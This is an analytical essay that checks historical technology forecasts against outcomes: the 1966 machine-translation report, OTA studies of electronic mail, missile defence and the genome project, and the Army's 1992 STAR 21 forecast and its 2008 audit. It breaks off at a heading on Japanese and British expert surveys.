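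Free web translation arrived in 1997, when the search engine AltaVista began offering it with software from Systran. That software descended from the Georgetown system whose output the committee had printed as a bad example. The translations were still clumsy, but each user was translating a page only for himself, and the committee's formula favoured machine translation when a document had a single reader. The committee had dismissed this case because so few documents had fewer than 18 readers. It did not foresee how many people would want to read texts that nobody would pay to have translated.

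Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, which made its translations much more fluent. Language models now translate a Russian physics paper into English that most physicists could use without editing, though people still check texts such as contracts and drug labels, where a mistranslation can do harm. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* credits translation research with leading to attention, a technique for weighing the relevant words of a text, and to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

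### Right for twenty years

A forecaster can be right year after year and still give a poor idea of the long run. If a technology has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, someone who says each January that it won't come that year has a 54% chance (0.97 to the power of 20) of being right twenty years running. Yet the technology has a 78% chance of arriving within fifty years. A forecaster can therefore be correct in saying there is "no immediate prospect" of a technology that will probably arrive within fifty years.

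The committee's forecast was adequate for an official deciding whether to renew a contract in 1967. It was of little use for planning decades ahead, as governments now want to do with AI, because it did not distinguish a technology thirty years off from one that would never come. Yngve's letter was just as vague about dates, but it was a better guide to the long run because he named the cost of computing, which was already falling fast. The committee chose to count only current costs. That was sensible for comparing one year's bills, but the falling cost of computing was one of the few things a forecaster could have extrapolated in 1966.

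Hutchins also criticizes the committee for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian, and ignoring commerce and every other language. He also objects that it compared general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM that used only sentences suited to its 250-word vocabulary, and remarked that the older output was more readable. In a trial of postediting, eight translators found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, but the report's main text quotes at length one translator who disliked it.

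The complaint about scope is the most serious. The sponsors' own needs were narrow, but they had asked about the "general field of mechanical translation of foreign languages", so the committee could have looked further. The comparison with 1954 was unfair to the later systems, though it made a fair point about the demonstration. The demonstration had led its organisers to expect a solution within a few years, and that optimism needed correcting. Macdonald admitted that exaggerated claims had turned people against the subject, and Hutchins agrees that the committee was right to be sceptical and that the quality of the translations did not justify the money.

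### Did the report make itself true?

A forecast that a technology has no prospects can persuade sponsors to withdraw. Researchers then leave, progress stops, and the forecast looks correct. An auditor who saw only the outcome would credit the committee with foresight even though its forecast had caused the failure. To distinguish foresight from a self-fulfilling forecast, an auditor has to check whether support was already falling before the forecast and what happened where support continued.

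American funding for machine translation was falling before the committee met. The committee's accounts show that the Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 and $600,000 in 1963, although its spending jumped to $2 million in 1964, when an upgraded translation machine went into full service. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. The National Research Council later estimated that funding fell from about $10 million in 1960 to $1 million in 1970. The 1960 figure looks much too high, because ALPAC counted about $20 million from all agencies over roughly a decade, and Hutchins thinks only $12 million or $13 million of that went to American translation research.

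Some work on machine translation continued after 1966. Wayne State University kept its project going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and the Defense Department paid for an English–Vietnamese system in the early 1970s. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges* (2008) nevertheless repeats the common view that the report eliminated nearly all government support for more than two decades. Agencies also kept using machine translation because, as Slocum (1984) points out, they had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly. The damage to the field's reputation may have mattered as much as the lost funding. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in the subject was "almost shameful", which is unlikely to have attracted students.

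Work on machine translation continued in other countries. A Canadian system was translating weather forecasts by the late 1970s, and a group in Grenoble worked on translation to and from French. By 1984 the European Community had a large programme and Japan was funding many projects, according to King (1984), although some researchers feared another report like the 1966 one. At least twenty systems in Japan could translate from English into Japanese by 1989. But the best systems abroad also worked mainly in restricted subjects, and Japanese developers who rated their output about 80% acceptable had tested it on texts chosen to suit their machines. These results suggest that American budget cuts were not the main obstacle to good general-purpose translation, which should otherwise have appeared first in one of these places.

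The comparison is imperfect because Japanese and English are an unusually difficult pair and because, as Hutchins (1990) writes in *Out of the Shadows*, the American report influenced funding throughout the world. Still, the statistical methods that eventually worked needed powerful computers and millions of words of digital bilingual text, both of which were hard to get in 1970. The committee probably delayed American work on narrow, practical systems like the Canadian one by some years, but it is much less likely to have delayed general translation by decades.

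## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own source of advice on technology. Many members resented depending on the executive branch for technical advice, which often came from the people who wanted money for a project. OTA began work in 1974 and closed on 29 September 1995, after a new Republican majority cut off its funding. By then it had issued about 750 publications.

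### How the office worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *The OTA Legacy*, the agency's archive on CD-ROM, describes how a study usually ran. The chair of a congressional committee requested it, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party, and the board decided whether to go ahead. OTA's staff of about 200 researched and wrote the reports, with help from contractors. For each major study they recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts.

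Blair (1994), who was an assistant director of the agency, adds in *Technology Assessment* that as many as a hundred outsiders might review a draft. When the board voted to release a report, it certified that the staff had consulted widely and fairly, and its members did not have to like the conclusions. One member voted to release a study of the textile industry and attacked some of its policy options in a press release the next day.

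The staff did not try to get the advisers to agree. Blair explains that Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study if a consensus had been possible. The 1985 panel on missile defence included the physicists Richard Garwin, a leading critic of President Reagan's plans, and Frederick Seitz, who supported them. Unlike members of a National Research Council (NRC) committee, neither man had to sign the report, so the staff could print each side's arguments and take responsibility for the findings themselves.

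OTA seldom recommended anything. Its staff set out policy options and the likely consequences of each, and left the choice to Congress. This was one reason they often wrote scenarios instead of dated forecasts. The future of electronic mail, for example, depended partly on what Congress would let the Postal Service do, so a single forecast would have required assuming the decision that the study was meant to inform. A firm prediction on a divisive subject would also have given one party a reason to distrust the agency.

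Scenarios show readers which assumptions matter, but they are hard to audit. If the staff describe five futures, one may come close to what happened even though no one forecast it. An auditor therefore has to find the future the staff treated as their base case, or the range they called plausible.

### What the retrospectives cover

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the accuracy of OTA's forecasts across its whole output. The retrospectives mostly judge its usefulness, influence and procedure. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, collects opinions on whether OTA duplicated other bodies' work, finished on time, was objective, cost too much and listened to the public. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, and Representative Rush Holt disagreed about the timeliness of its reports, but neither was discussing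 whether the forecasts in them had come true. Walker complained that too many reports arrived well after Congress had decided, while Holt thought them so timely that many were still useful in 2006.

Other reviews have the same gap. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), a review by the agency's own staff, examined how well OTA served Congress. A later study for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, criticised OTA in general terms for failing to identify the social effects that seemingly unrelated technologies can have in combination, but it did not count the misses.

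The three cases below cover the displacement of an old technology, a promised breakthrough and a large scientific project. Three cases are too few to establish an error rate for about 750 publications, and these are well-known reports, not a random sample. Even a random sample of three with one bad miss would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, at the 95% confidence level.

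### Electronic mail and the Postal Service

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982) estimated how quickly electronic messages and payments would replace letters. The office sorted the mail of 1977 by content, sender and recipient, and judged that electronic systems could handle about two-thirds of it. It then assumed that demand would grow by 2% a year and subtracted the mail that fully electronic messages and payments would replace. Hybrid mail, which travels electronically but reaches the recipient as a printed letter, still counted toward the Postal Service's total.

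The analysts assumed that each electronic service would spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, growing quickly at first and more slowly as fewer letters remained to replace. Electronic payments, for example, would reach 5% of their potential in 1985 and initially grow by 20% a year. On such a curve,

years from 5% to 75% = [ln(0.75 / 0.25) − ln(0.05 / 0.95)] / 0.20 ≈ 20

so payments would reach 75% of their potential in 2005. With growth of 10% a year, the same change would take forty years. The date therefore depends heavily on a growth rate that the analysts had to estimate when hardly anyone was using the services.

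The table compares the base case with the volumes the Postal Service (USPS) later recorded, including the separate series in its *First-Class Mail Volume Since 1926*. All figures are in billions of pieces.

| Year | All mail, base case | All mail, actual | First-class, base case | First-class, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 115.7 | 140.1 | 70.7 | 72.4 |
| 1990 | 118.2 | 166.3 | 70.8 | 89.3 |
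| 1995 | 106.2 | 180.7 | 60.8 | 96.3 |
| 2000 | 88.5 | 207.9 | 44.9 | 103.5 |

OTA greatly overestimated how quickly electronic mail would displace paper mail. Its staff wrote that "under any plausible scenario" the Postal Service would probably handle 70 to 110 billion pieces in 2000. The actual figure was almost twice the top of that range. They also expected volume to peak within ten years and to fall below its 1981 level sometime in the 1990s. It peaked in 2006 and did not fall below the 1981 level until 2025, so the forecast of when it would fall below that level has a signed error of at least +26 years.

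Slow adoption explains only part of the error, because the analysts also underestimated mail other than first-class. Their base case for first-class mail in 1985 was nearly right, but the Postal Service carried 68 billion pieces of other mail that year, mostly advertising, compared with the 45 billion they had expected. By 2000, other mail accounted for about half of the total miss. The analysts had noted that third-class mail, the main category for advertising, had grown by 52% in ten years. They tested a case in which it shrank, but no comparable case in which it grew rapidly. Computers probably contributed to its growth by making it cheap to address mail to selected households.

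OTA correctly forecast that first-class mail volume would fall, but it got the date wrong. Volume peaked in 2001 and fell to 44.4 billion pieces in 2024, slightly below OTA's base case for 2000. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *How has mail volume changed over time?* attributes most of the decline in mail since 2006 to digital alternatives. An auditor in 2000 would have called the forecast a complete failure, but today it would be judged 24 years early.

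Trend extrapolation was much more accurate at first. The analysts knew that mail had grown by about 3% a year since the Second World War. Extending that rate from 1981, with no allowance for electronic mail, gives 193 billion pieces in 2000, only 7% too low, whereas OTA's base case was 57% too low. But the same rate gives about 404 billion pieces in 2025, nearly four times the actual figure. The trend was therefore more useful for planning post offices in the 1990s, but OTA's warning was more useful for thinking about the Postal Service's long-run future.

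OTA lowered one earlier forecast, but its own was still much too high. The electronics company RCA had expected a market of 25 billion pieces of hybrid mail a year, and OTA's staff thought 7 to 17 billion in twenty years was more prudent. The Postal Service had just launched a hybrid service, E-COM, but dismantled it in 1985, according to The Postal Record (2023). OTA also thought the Postal Service would need 20 to 25% fewer workers in 2000 than the 667,000 it had in 1980. Congress's auditors, the GAO, had published a similar warning in *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force*. The workforce instead grew to nearly 800,000 career employees by the end of the 1990s.

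It seems fair to grade the study as a forecast. The staff wrote that they did not intend it as a prediction, but they also told planners that it was "reasonable to assume" a significant decline in the 1990s, and any official would have read that as a prediction. Their better excuse is that they had admitted to optimistic assumptions about how much mail electronic services could eventually take. This helps explain why the base case erred in the direction it did, but not why the range was so narrow. OTA ran eight alternatives to the base case, nearly all of which changed only one assumption, and none produced more than 110.8 billion pieces in 2000. The run that postponed fully electronic mail did so by only three years.

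### Missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to look for a way. Officials hoped to decide on a system in the early or mid-1990s and to deploy it near the end of the century. Two congressional committees asked OTA to assess the prospects.

The main finding of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) was that assured survival of the American population "appears impossible to achieve if the Soviets are determined to deny it". The staff thought it possible, but not very likely, that defences would improve faster than the weapons they had to stop. They were more hopeful about protecting missile silos, for which the technology was "reasonably well in hand". The report gave no date or probability for this base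 case.

The staff described five hypothetical levels of defence instead of giving a numerical range. The lowest consisted of short-range rockets guarding silos and other hardened sites. The highest had several layers, including weapons in orbit and powerful ground-based lasers aimed by mirrors in space. The staff stressed that they were not predicting anyone would build such a system, and that nobody could yet say how well an affordable one would work.

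Protecting cities is much harder than protecting silos. Suppose an enemy launches 10,000 warheads at a defence with three layers, each of which stops 90% of what reaches it. Then 10,000 × 0.1³ = 10 warheads get through, enough to destroy several cities. If decoys and other countermeasures reduce each layer's effectiveness to 70%, 10,000 × 0.3³ = 270 get through. A defence of silos can succeed even if many warheads get through, because it only has to save enough missiles for retaliation.

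The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently, which they would not if they shared faulty software. OTA's follow-up study, *SDI* (1988), examined this problem. It concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*.

The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so no one learned how it would have responded to a deployed system. The Clinton administration ended the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993. Since 2004 the United States has kept a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. No country can protect its population from an all-out Russian attack. In 2025 President Trump ordered another attempt, now called Golden Dome, which again includes interceptors in space. OTA's scepticism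 has so far held up for four decades, with no visible error in either direction.

This success deserves only moderate credit. Most promises of a perfect weapon fail, so a habitual sceptic would have done just as well. OTA's staff also noted that the Reagan administration seemed to agree with them about assured survival, so the finding was less daring than the public argument suggested. But their reasoning depended on an opponent's ability to improve its own weapons, a difficulty that better technology alone does not remove, whereas the 1940 verdict on the aircraft gas turbine rested on the limits of the machinery of its day.

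Critics at the time were more interested in whether OTA was biased. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, questioned OTA's balance and suggested that the office might have compromised national security. On missile defence, it mainly criticised *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), an earlier background paper that OTA had commissioned from a physicist. According to the Congressional Research Service, experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, disputed the background paper's technical accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by OTA's director stood by it. Later events can't settle the charge of bias, since a biased sceptic and a neutral one would have made the same forecast.

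### The human genome

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and a National Research Council (NRC) committee both reported on proposals to map human genes and to read all three billion chemical letters of human DNA. OTA's report, *Mapping Our Genes*, has the subtitle "How Big? How Fast?" but deals largely with policy. According to its abstract, it surveyed the debate and concentrated on the points that most affected Congress's options. The NRC report contains a clearer forecast to check.

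The NRC committee wanted a special effort over the next two decades. In a passage reprinted in The Scientist's *NAS Report*, its members admitted that the needed capabilities "do not yet exist" but thought the prospects of developing them were good. They recommended spending $200 million a year. Federal agencies then planned a fifteen-year project that would begin in October 1990 and cost about $3 billion, a total Anderson had already reported in *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership*. The base case was therefore $3 billion and completion in 2005. If the NRC's two decades count as an outer limit, the range of completion dates extends to 2008.

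The project's leaders announced its completion in April 2003, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The signed error is −2 years against the agencies' plan and −5 against the NRC's outer limit, so the experts were slightly too pessimistic about both time and money. But the 2003 sequence covered only about 92% of the genome. The rest was largely repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not read. Another group published the first complete sequence in 2022, so the error against the agencies' 2005 date is +17 years if completion means sequencing the whole genome.

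The planners also had more control over the result than most forecasters do. Congress paid roughly what they had asked for, which helped keep the cost close to the estimate, and in 1998 the planners moved the target date up to 2003 after a private company, Celera, promised to finish first. They still had to predict how much sequence the money would buy, and they did so well, although most of the work relied on automated versions of a 1977 method rather than a wholly new technology. Geneticists did worse at estimating the number of human genes, which no budget could influence. Anderson gives the common estimate of "100,000 or so genes", but the human genome has only about 20,000 that carry instructions for proteins.

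The NRC committee's success is evidence against the idea that experts who must agree always predict that the existing trend will continue. Its members included David Botstein, a geneticist who had spoken out against an early version of the project, and they still signed a report that depended on large improvements in technology. OTA's postal study also fits the idea poorly, because its authors were free to report disagreement and still gave too narrow a range. They erred by expecting a dramatic change a generation too soon.

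## The Army's 1992 technology forecast, graded in 2008

In March 1988 the US Army asked the National Research Council (NRC) to forecast the technologies most likely to matter in ground warfare over at least the next thirty years. The NRC published its forecast, *STAR 21* (Strategic Technologies for the Army), in 1992. Lyons and colleagues gave the predictions a C in 2008, after the Army's chief scientist, Thomas Killion, asked how good they had been.

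The 2008 audit covers a whole report instead of a few famous mistakes. It found that the NRC's experts had usually been too optimistic about the technologies they listed and had hardly mentioned the spread of the internet, the largest change of the period. But some of the grades are wrong when checked against the original text, and others would be different today.

### How the experts worked

The NRC divided the subject among nine technology groups and eight panels on military systems. More than a hundred people took part, and they held over a hundred meetings. The technology groups were small. Four people covered computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics, three covered electronics and sensors, and two covered propulsion and power.

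A final committee of sixteen wrote the main report, which records their consensus. They did not ask all the other participants to sign it. According to the preface, most of those participants agreed with most of the text, and the committee noted significant disagreements, often in footnotes.

Eight groups forecast the technology that would probably be available in 10 to 15 years, early enough for the Army to build it into equipment by 2020. Their fields were computers and robotics; electronics and sensors; optics and directed energy, which includes laser weapons; biotechnology; materials; propulsion and power; manufacturing; and environmental and atmospheric science. A separate panel of twelve then forecast eleven trends in research over 30 years or more, such as the "information explosion" and the design of materials by computer.

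In its conclusions, the National Research Council committee expected the "explosive rate of technological progress" of the previous three decades to continue and perhaps increase.

### What the graders found

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 19 scientists at the Army Research Office about the long-term trends, and senior scientists from the Army's laboratories about the eight fields. All but two of the interviews were by telephone or email. Most interviewees worked from a summary of the forecast, not the full text of about 675 pages. They said which of its predictions had been about right, too low, too high or simply wrong, and which developments it had missed. Each section received a grade from A to F.

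| Verdict | Topics listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | Silicon as the main material for chips, faster computers, biosensors |
| Underestimated | 6 | Computer memory, distributed processing, optoelectronics |
| Overestimated | 27 | Electromagnetic guns, sensor fusion, automatic target recognition |
| Wrong | 23 | A computer language for commanding battles, vacuum transistors, spider-silk materials |
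| Missed | 22 | The internet, wireless communications, hand-held satellite navigation |

The counts come from the audit's appendix and add up to 106, although the summary gives the total as 104. At least one topic, neural networks, appears under both "overestimated" and "wrong". The number of underestimated topics is four in one passage and six in the appendix. These discrepancies do not change the main result that the topics divide about evenly among four categories, with very few in the fifth.

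The overall C is slightly harsh. Of the 19 sections, ten received a B, seven a C and two a D. If a B is worth three points, a C two and a D one, the average is

(10 × 3 + 7 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 19 ≈ 2.4

or nearly halfway from a C to a B. Both Ds went to sections on manufacturing, which the graders thought too short.

Some of the successes were impressive. The electronics group predicted computers capable of a trillion calculations a second and said they would need many processors working in parallel. Such a machine existed by the end of 1996. But the group had illustrated the idea with about a hundred exotic processors, while the actual machine used more than seven thousand ordinary Intel chips.

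Guns were among the worst disappointments. In an electrothermal-chemical gun, a pulse of electricity creates a very hot plasma that burns the propellant. The National Research Council's propulsion group thought such a gun might fire a shell 30 to 40% faster than an ordinary one. That would give a shell of the same weight 69 to 96% more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. An electromagnetic gun uses no propellant. Its power supply was too bulky for a compact vehicle, but the group expected it to shrink substantially within a few years. By 2008 the Army had dropped the electrothermal-chemical gun from its plans for new vehicles, and its specialists thought the electromagnetic gun was still about twenty years away.

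The experts also expected too much of sensor fusion, which combines the signals from several sensors into one picture. The optics group wanted a system that could identify incoming missiles and aircraft without human help and with "100 percent target validation". In 2008 Lyons and colleagues reported that sensor fusion had not yet happened, and that the Army had plenty of images but machines could not interpret them well.

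Among the technologies the experts did list, overestimates outnumbered underestimates by more than four to one. The real imbalance is larger, because about twenty of the 23 "wrong" forecasts were also for technologies that had not arrived or that the Army had not adopted. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that committees lean toward the status quo, since the experts expected a great deal of change, though much of it in the wrong technologies.

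The audit cannot show how far off the forecast's dates were. "Overestimated" meant that progress had been slower than forecast, and "wrong" usually meant that a technology had produced no results by 2008. A technology running twenty years late could fall in the same category as one that would never work.

### How much of the internet was missing

Lyons and colleagues considered the World Wide Web the most important omission, along with the growing number of personal computers connected to it. They also listed wireless communications, search engines, blogs and instant messaging. By 2008 soldiers were using blogs to share battlefield experiences.

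However, the forecast included much of what made the web possible. The computer group expected "massively distributed worldwide networks" by 2020, and network connections anywhere in the field. It wrote that users would move easily among text, photographs, video and speech through hypermedia, which links items of different kinds, as web pages do. The optics group described fibre-optic networks with radio links to mobile users. Elsewhere, the National Research Council imagined each soldier with a personal computer, "perhaps shirt pocket size".

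The experts predicted that commanders would watch the battle on networked screens and soldiers would look things up in electronic manuals, but they did not imagine the public using such technology to shop, publish or search. They anticipated the web's components but not the web itself. They underestimated the effect of networks, foreseeing a powerful military tool but missing a change in civilian life that would also change armies.

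The committee had little chance of naming the web itself. It says the technology assessments were largely complete before the missile defence programme's change of direction, announced by President Bush in January 1991, and Tim Berners-Lee opened the web to the public that August. The internet, however, had already grown out of a Defense Department project, and the number of computers connected to it had roughly doubled in a year, from about 160,000 in late 1989 to more than 300,000 in late 1990. If the committee had assumed that the number would keep doubling every year, it would have predicted some 300 million connected computers in 2000. That would have been about three times the real figure, which was nearer 100 million, but the Army would have had warning that the network would not remain a tool for specialists.

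### Problems with the audit

The graders were well qualified but not independent. All the experts interviewed worked for the Army or at the National Defense University, which is part of the Defense Department. Richard Chait, one of the three auditors, had been the Army's liaison to the executive committee of the original study. Albert Sciarretta, who had been a liaison to one of its subcommittees, graded the section on computers and robotics with Lyons. These connections could have made the graders more or less generous. The interviewees told Lyons and colleagues that such studies helped them justify their budgets, which gave them some reason to approve of the study regardless of its accuracy.

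Several verdicts conflict with what the experts had written:

| Topic | Verdict in 2008 | What the experts wrote in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Missed | Computer warfare would involve information security, viruses and sabotage |
| Information overload | Missed | Commanders needed information "without overwhelming them" |
| Infrared sensors that need no cooling | Missed | A captioned photograph shows one, for infantry night vision |
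| Weather modification | Wrong | It did not merit Army investment at the time |
| Magnetic detection of tanks | Wrong | Background noise would probably hide the tank |

Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that some of the developments their interviewees called missing, such as tiny unmanned aircraft, appear elsewhere in the study, but they left these items in the list of omissions. The list is also weak because the auditors asked specialists what was missing instead of starting from an independent account of the period's important developments. The specialists often named details of their own subjects, such as control theory or the forces between molecules in chemical models.

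The topics also vary enormously in size. The internet, the personal computer and the "information age" together count as one missed topic, while a proposal to make explosives in thin layers counts as one wrong prediction. An official who read the forecast would have lost much more by overlooking the internet than by expecting layered explosives, so an even split among four categories is a poor measure of how useful the forecast was.

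The graders also applied different standards of success to different predictions. They counted portable biological production as correct because the Army had a project under way to demonstrate it, and bioelectronics because it had become an active research area. But they marked RISC, a simplified design for computer processors, as wrong because it "came and went". That was a mistake, since RISC processors from the British firm ARM were in most of the world's mobile phones in 2008.

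Finally, the audit does not account for how confident the experts were. They wrote that lasers powered by a beam of electrons "might conceivably" destroy missiles by 2020, and only after difficult breakthroughs. The graders marked this wrong, as they would have marked a firm forecast. Under the lexicon Mullins used in his audit, it would not have counted as a prediction. A later auditor cannot correct this problem because the experts rarely gave probabilities.

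### The same forecasts in 2026

The audit's most important weakness is that it was done too early. Many of the forecasts named 2020, twelve years after the grading. Under Mullins's success window of 30% of the horizon, a forecast made in 1992 for 2020 would count as correct if the event came between late 2011 and early 2028, and the graders finished before that window opened.

The computer group expected walking and running robots to be in use by 2020. In 2008 the graders marked this forecast as wrong because the Army had not adopted such robots. In 2020 Boston Dynamics put a four-legged robot on general sale, and armed forces have since used similar machines for patrols and reconnaissance.

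The table compares the 2008 verdicts on five other forecasts with how they look now.

| Forecast in 1992 | Verdict in 2008 | Position in 2026 | Verdict from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks could transform military systems | Overestimated, and also wrong | They are the basis of nearly all modern AI | Right about their importance, wrong about the hardware |
| Automatic target recognition will improve greatly | Overestimated | Software finds vehicles in drone video | Mostly right, but less reliable than promised |
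| Military robots will resemble smart mines more than soldiers | Wrong | Cheap drones that explode on their targets are common | Largely right |
| Language software will understand long texts in well-defined subjects | About right | Language models handle almost any subject | Underestimated |
| Electromagnetic guns may join the arsenal | Overestimated | No army has one in service | Still overestimated |

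Neural networks are the clearest case. These are programs or circuits that learn from examples and are made of many simple connected units. The experts had disagreed about them. The electronics group thought they could bring "revolutionary changes to military systems" if enough effort went into building them as chips. The optics group hoped to build them with light instead of electricity and expected them eventually to recognise targets and understand speech. The computer group acknowledged some spectacular successes in recognising patterns but saw "no convincing argument" that their resemblance to brains would make them superior in intelligence. It advised the Army to let civilian researchers take the lead.

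In 2008 the graders could find little use for neural networks in the Army. Four years later a neural network won by a wide margin in a leading contest to recognise objects in photographs, and most of the field soon changed direction. The enthusiasts of 1992 now look right about the importance of neural networks, though they were less accurate about how people would build them. The electronics group had expected compact chips that depended little on software, but today's networks are very large programs running on digital processors. Optical versions remain experimental. The computer group was too doubtful about what neural networks could do, but it was right that civilians would lead.

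Whether the enthusiasts' forecast was too early or too late depends on which of their target dates an auditor uses. If the target is useful neural networks within 15 years, by 2007, the signed error is +5 years, because the breakthrough came in 2012. The error is −3 years if the target is military use by 2020, because in 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, which uses neural networks to find objects in drone video.

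Maven also changes the verdict on target recognition. The electronics group's forecast was unusually precise. The best systems of 1992, when set to find half the real targets, raised one false alarm per 10 square kilometres, and the group thought this might fall to one per 100 or 1,000. Published figures do not show whether the Army has reached that level. By 2024, however, American officers were using Maven to help choose targets for air strikes in the Middle East. People still check the results, so the "100 percent" reliability that the optics group wanted has not been achieved.

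The forecast that compared battlefield robots to smart mines has gained the most credibility since 2008. The computer group wrote that these robots would be specialised, inexpensive and far more numerous than crewed weapons, and that countermeasures could quickly make them obsolete. The comparison looked foolish in 2008, when the Army's best-known ground robots were machines that operators steered toward roadside bombs. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have each built attack drones by the million, and both keep redesigning them to get round the other's jamming. The comparison is not exact, because most of these drones fly and still have a human pilot, but they resemble smart mines more than mechanical soldiers.

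Later evidence can also lower a grade. The committee thought battlefield energy weapons able to damage the body of even a light aircraft were "highly unlikely" within thirty years. Nobody had reason to object in 2008, but in 2014 the US Navy put a laser that could burn through small drones on a ship in the Persian Gulf. The auditors' own specialists did no better than the original experts on electromagnetic guns. They thought the Army might have an artillery version by 2025 if its tests succeeded, but the Army has none, and the Navy stopped work on its version in 2021.

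These are selected cases, and a complete re-grading would leave many verdicts unchanged. For example, soldiers do not wear spider silk, and no field depot makes its own advanced chips. But the audit probably overstated how often the experts were permanently wrong, because some of the forecasts it counted as failures were only late.

### The Air Force's forecast of 1995

In November 1994 the Air Force asked its Scientific Advisory Board for a similar forecast. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *New World Vistas*, Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall wanted a "truly independent futuristic view" within about a year, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of von Kármán's *Toward New Horizons*. The board delivered its report of more than 2,000 pages, also titled *New World Vistas*, on 15 December 1995.

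The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board gave information technology a central place, and its forecast was strong on this subject, where the Army's was weakest. Its *Summary Volume* stated that commercial companies had overtaken defence organisations in the field and that conflict was moving into space and "even into cyberspace". Lyons and colleagues note that the volumes on information covered the internet, wireless networks, hand-held satellite navigation and computers inside almost every complex machine.

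The board's method helps to explain the emphasis. It began with what the Air Force needed to be able to do and then looked for technology that would help, whereas the Army's experts had begun with technology. Part of its reasoning came from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked out a simple theory of battle. In the best-known version,

fighting strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

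so doubling the effectiveness of each weapon doubles a force's strength, while doubling their number quadruples it. The Air Force could not afford many more aircraft. But the board argued that a force able to strike twice while its enemy responds once seems twice as large, and that the Air Force should therefore try to operate faster. Faster operations require faster information, which led the board to networks and sensors.

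The Air Force also had the advantage of starting later. By the end of 1995, millions of people were already using web browsers, so noticing the internet took much less foresight than it had in 1990. The comparison therefore cannot show that the Air Force had better forecasters.

Nobody has graded all the forecasts in *New World Vistas*, and its method would make that difficult. Lyons and colleagues complain that it often describes a desirable weapon without saying what prevented anyone from building it. One example is a small missile that would shoot down other missiles attacking an aircraft, which a reader could take as either a forecast or a request.

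The forecasts that can be checked had mixed results. The board expected the F-22 fighter in a decade, and perhaps a second new combat aircraft a decade after that. The Air Force declared the F-22 ready for combat on 15 December 2005, exactly ten years after the date on the forecast, and the first F-35 squadron was ready in 2015. Both dates were very accurate, though both programmes already existed and the government controlled their budgets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New World Vistas* identified another success, the forecast that uncrewed combat aircraft could become important. But the board also illustrated aircraft that would fight with high-power lasers and an orbital weapon that would destroy ballistic missiles with light, and neither is in service three decades later.

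### Timing, membership and method

Lyons and colleagues criticise how long the Army's study took. The Army requested it in 1988, and the NRC published it in 1992, by which time the Soviet Union had dissolved and some of the technology must have changed. They recommend that future studies take no more than eighteen months and that the Army repeat them at least every ten years.

The study took so long that its findings were out of date when they were published, but the delay does not explain why the forecast missed the web. An eighteen-month study that began in March 1988 would have ended in September 1989, before the first website existed. The omission depended on when the experts stopped writing. Repeating the study would have helped more than speeding it up, since a second one in the mid-1990s could hardly have overlooked the internet.

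The Navy's forecast supports this explanation. The NRC produced that one too, again using committees, with well over a hundred experts. It was published in 1997, five years after the Army's, and included a whole volume on information in warfare. This suggests that the date of the Army's forecast mattered more than any general inability of NRC committees to foresee a sharp break.

The committee's membership probably contributed more to the excessive optimism. Lyons and colleagues warn that one strong personality, or too many people from one speciality, can skew a forecast, and they believe they see such biases in the Army's study. They give no examples, but the membership list offers some clues. The sixteen committee members who wrote the main report included retired employees of Lockheed, TRW and the defence research organisation MITRE, as well as two generals, but nobody listed with a computer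 or telephone company. People from Apple, Texas Instruments and AT&T's Bell Laboratories served on the systems panels instead.

Dividing the work by field made matters worse. Each technology group wrote about its own field, and when the Army asked for a short list of the best opportunities, representatives of each group nominated one or two technologies from that field. A subcommittee reviewed the nominations and settled on nine, including electric drives for vehicles, new sensors, lasers and genetically engineered materials. Nobody was responsible for developments that crossed fields. Computer networks, satellite links and optical fibre were assigned to three different groups, and the internet needed all of them. Lyons and colleagues sensibly recommend that a single committee study computers, electronics and communications together.

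We cannot say how much each of these causes mattered, because the later Air Force and Navy studies differed from the Army's in organisation as well as date. Also, no one asked individual forecasters the same questions in 1992, so the audit cannot show that the Army would have done better without a committee.

Two disagreements that appear only in the forecast's footnotes offer a small test of whether the experts' apparent agreement hid useful doubts. The propulsion group wanted to power high-altitude surveillance aircraft by beaming microwaves at them from the ground. The panel on aircraft thought this a poor idea because an enemy could easily detect the beam and attack the transmitter, and so far the panel has been right. The optics group recommended controlling vehicles and long-range missiles through a trailing optical fibre, which members of the main committee doubted was practical. The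 optics group turned out to be right. Since 2024 Russia and Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones on such fibres, often for ten kilometres or more, because jammers cannot cut the link.

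## Repeated expert surveys in Japan and Britain

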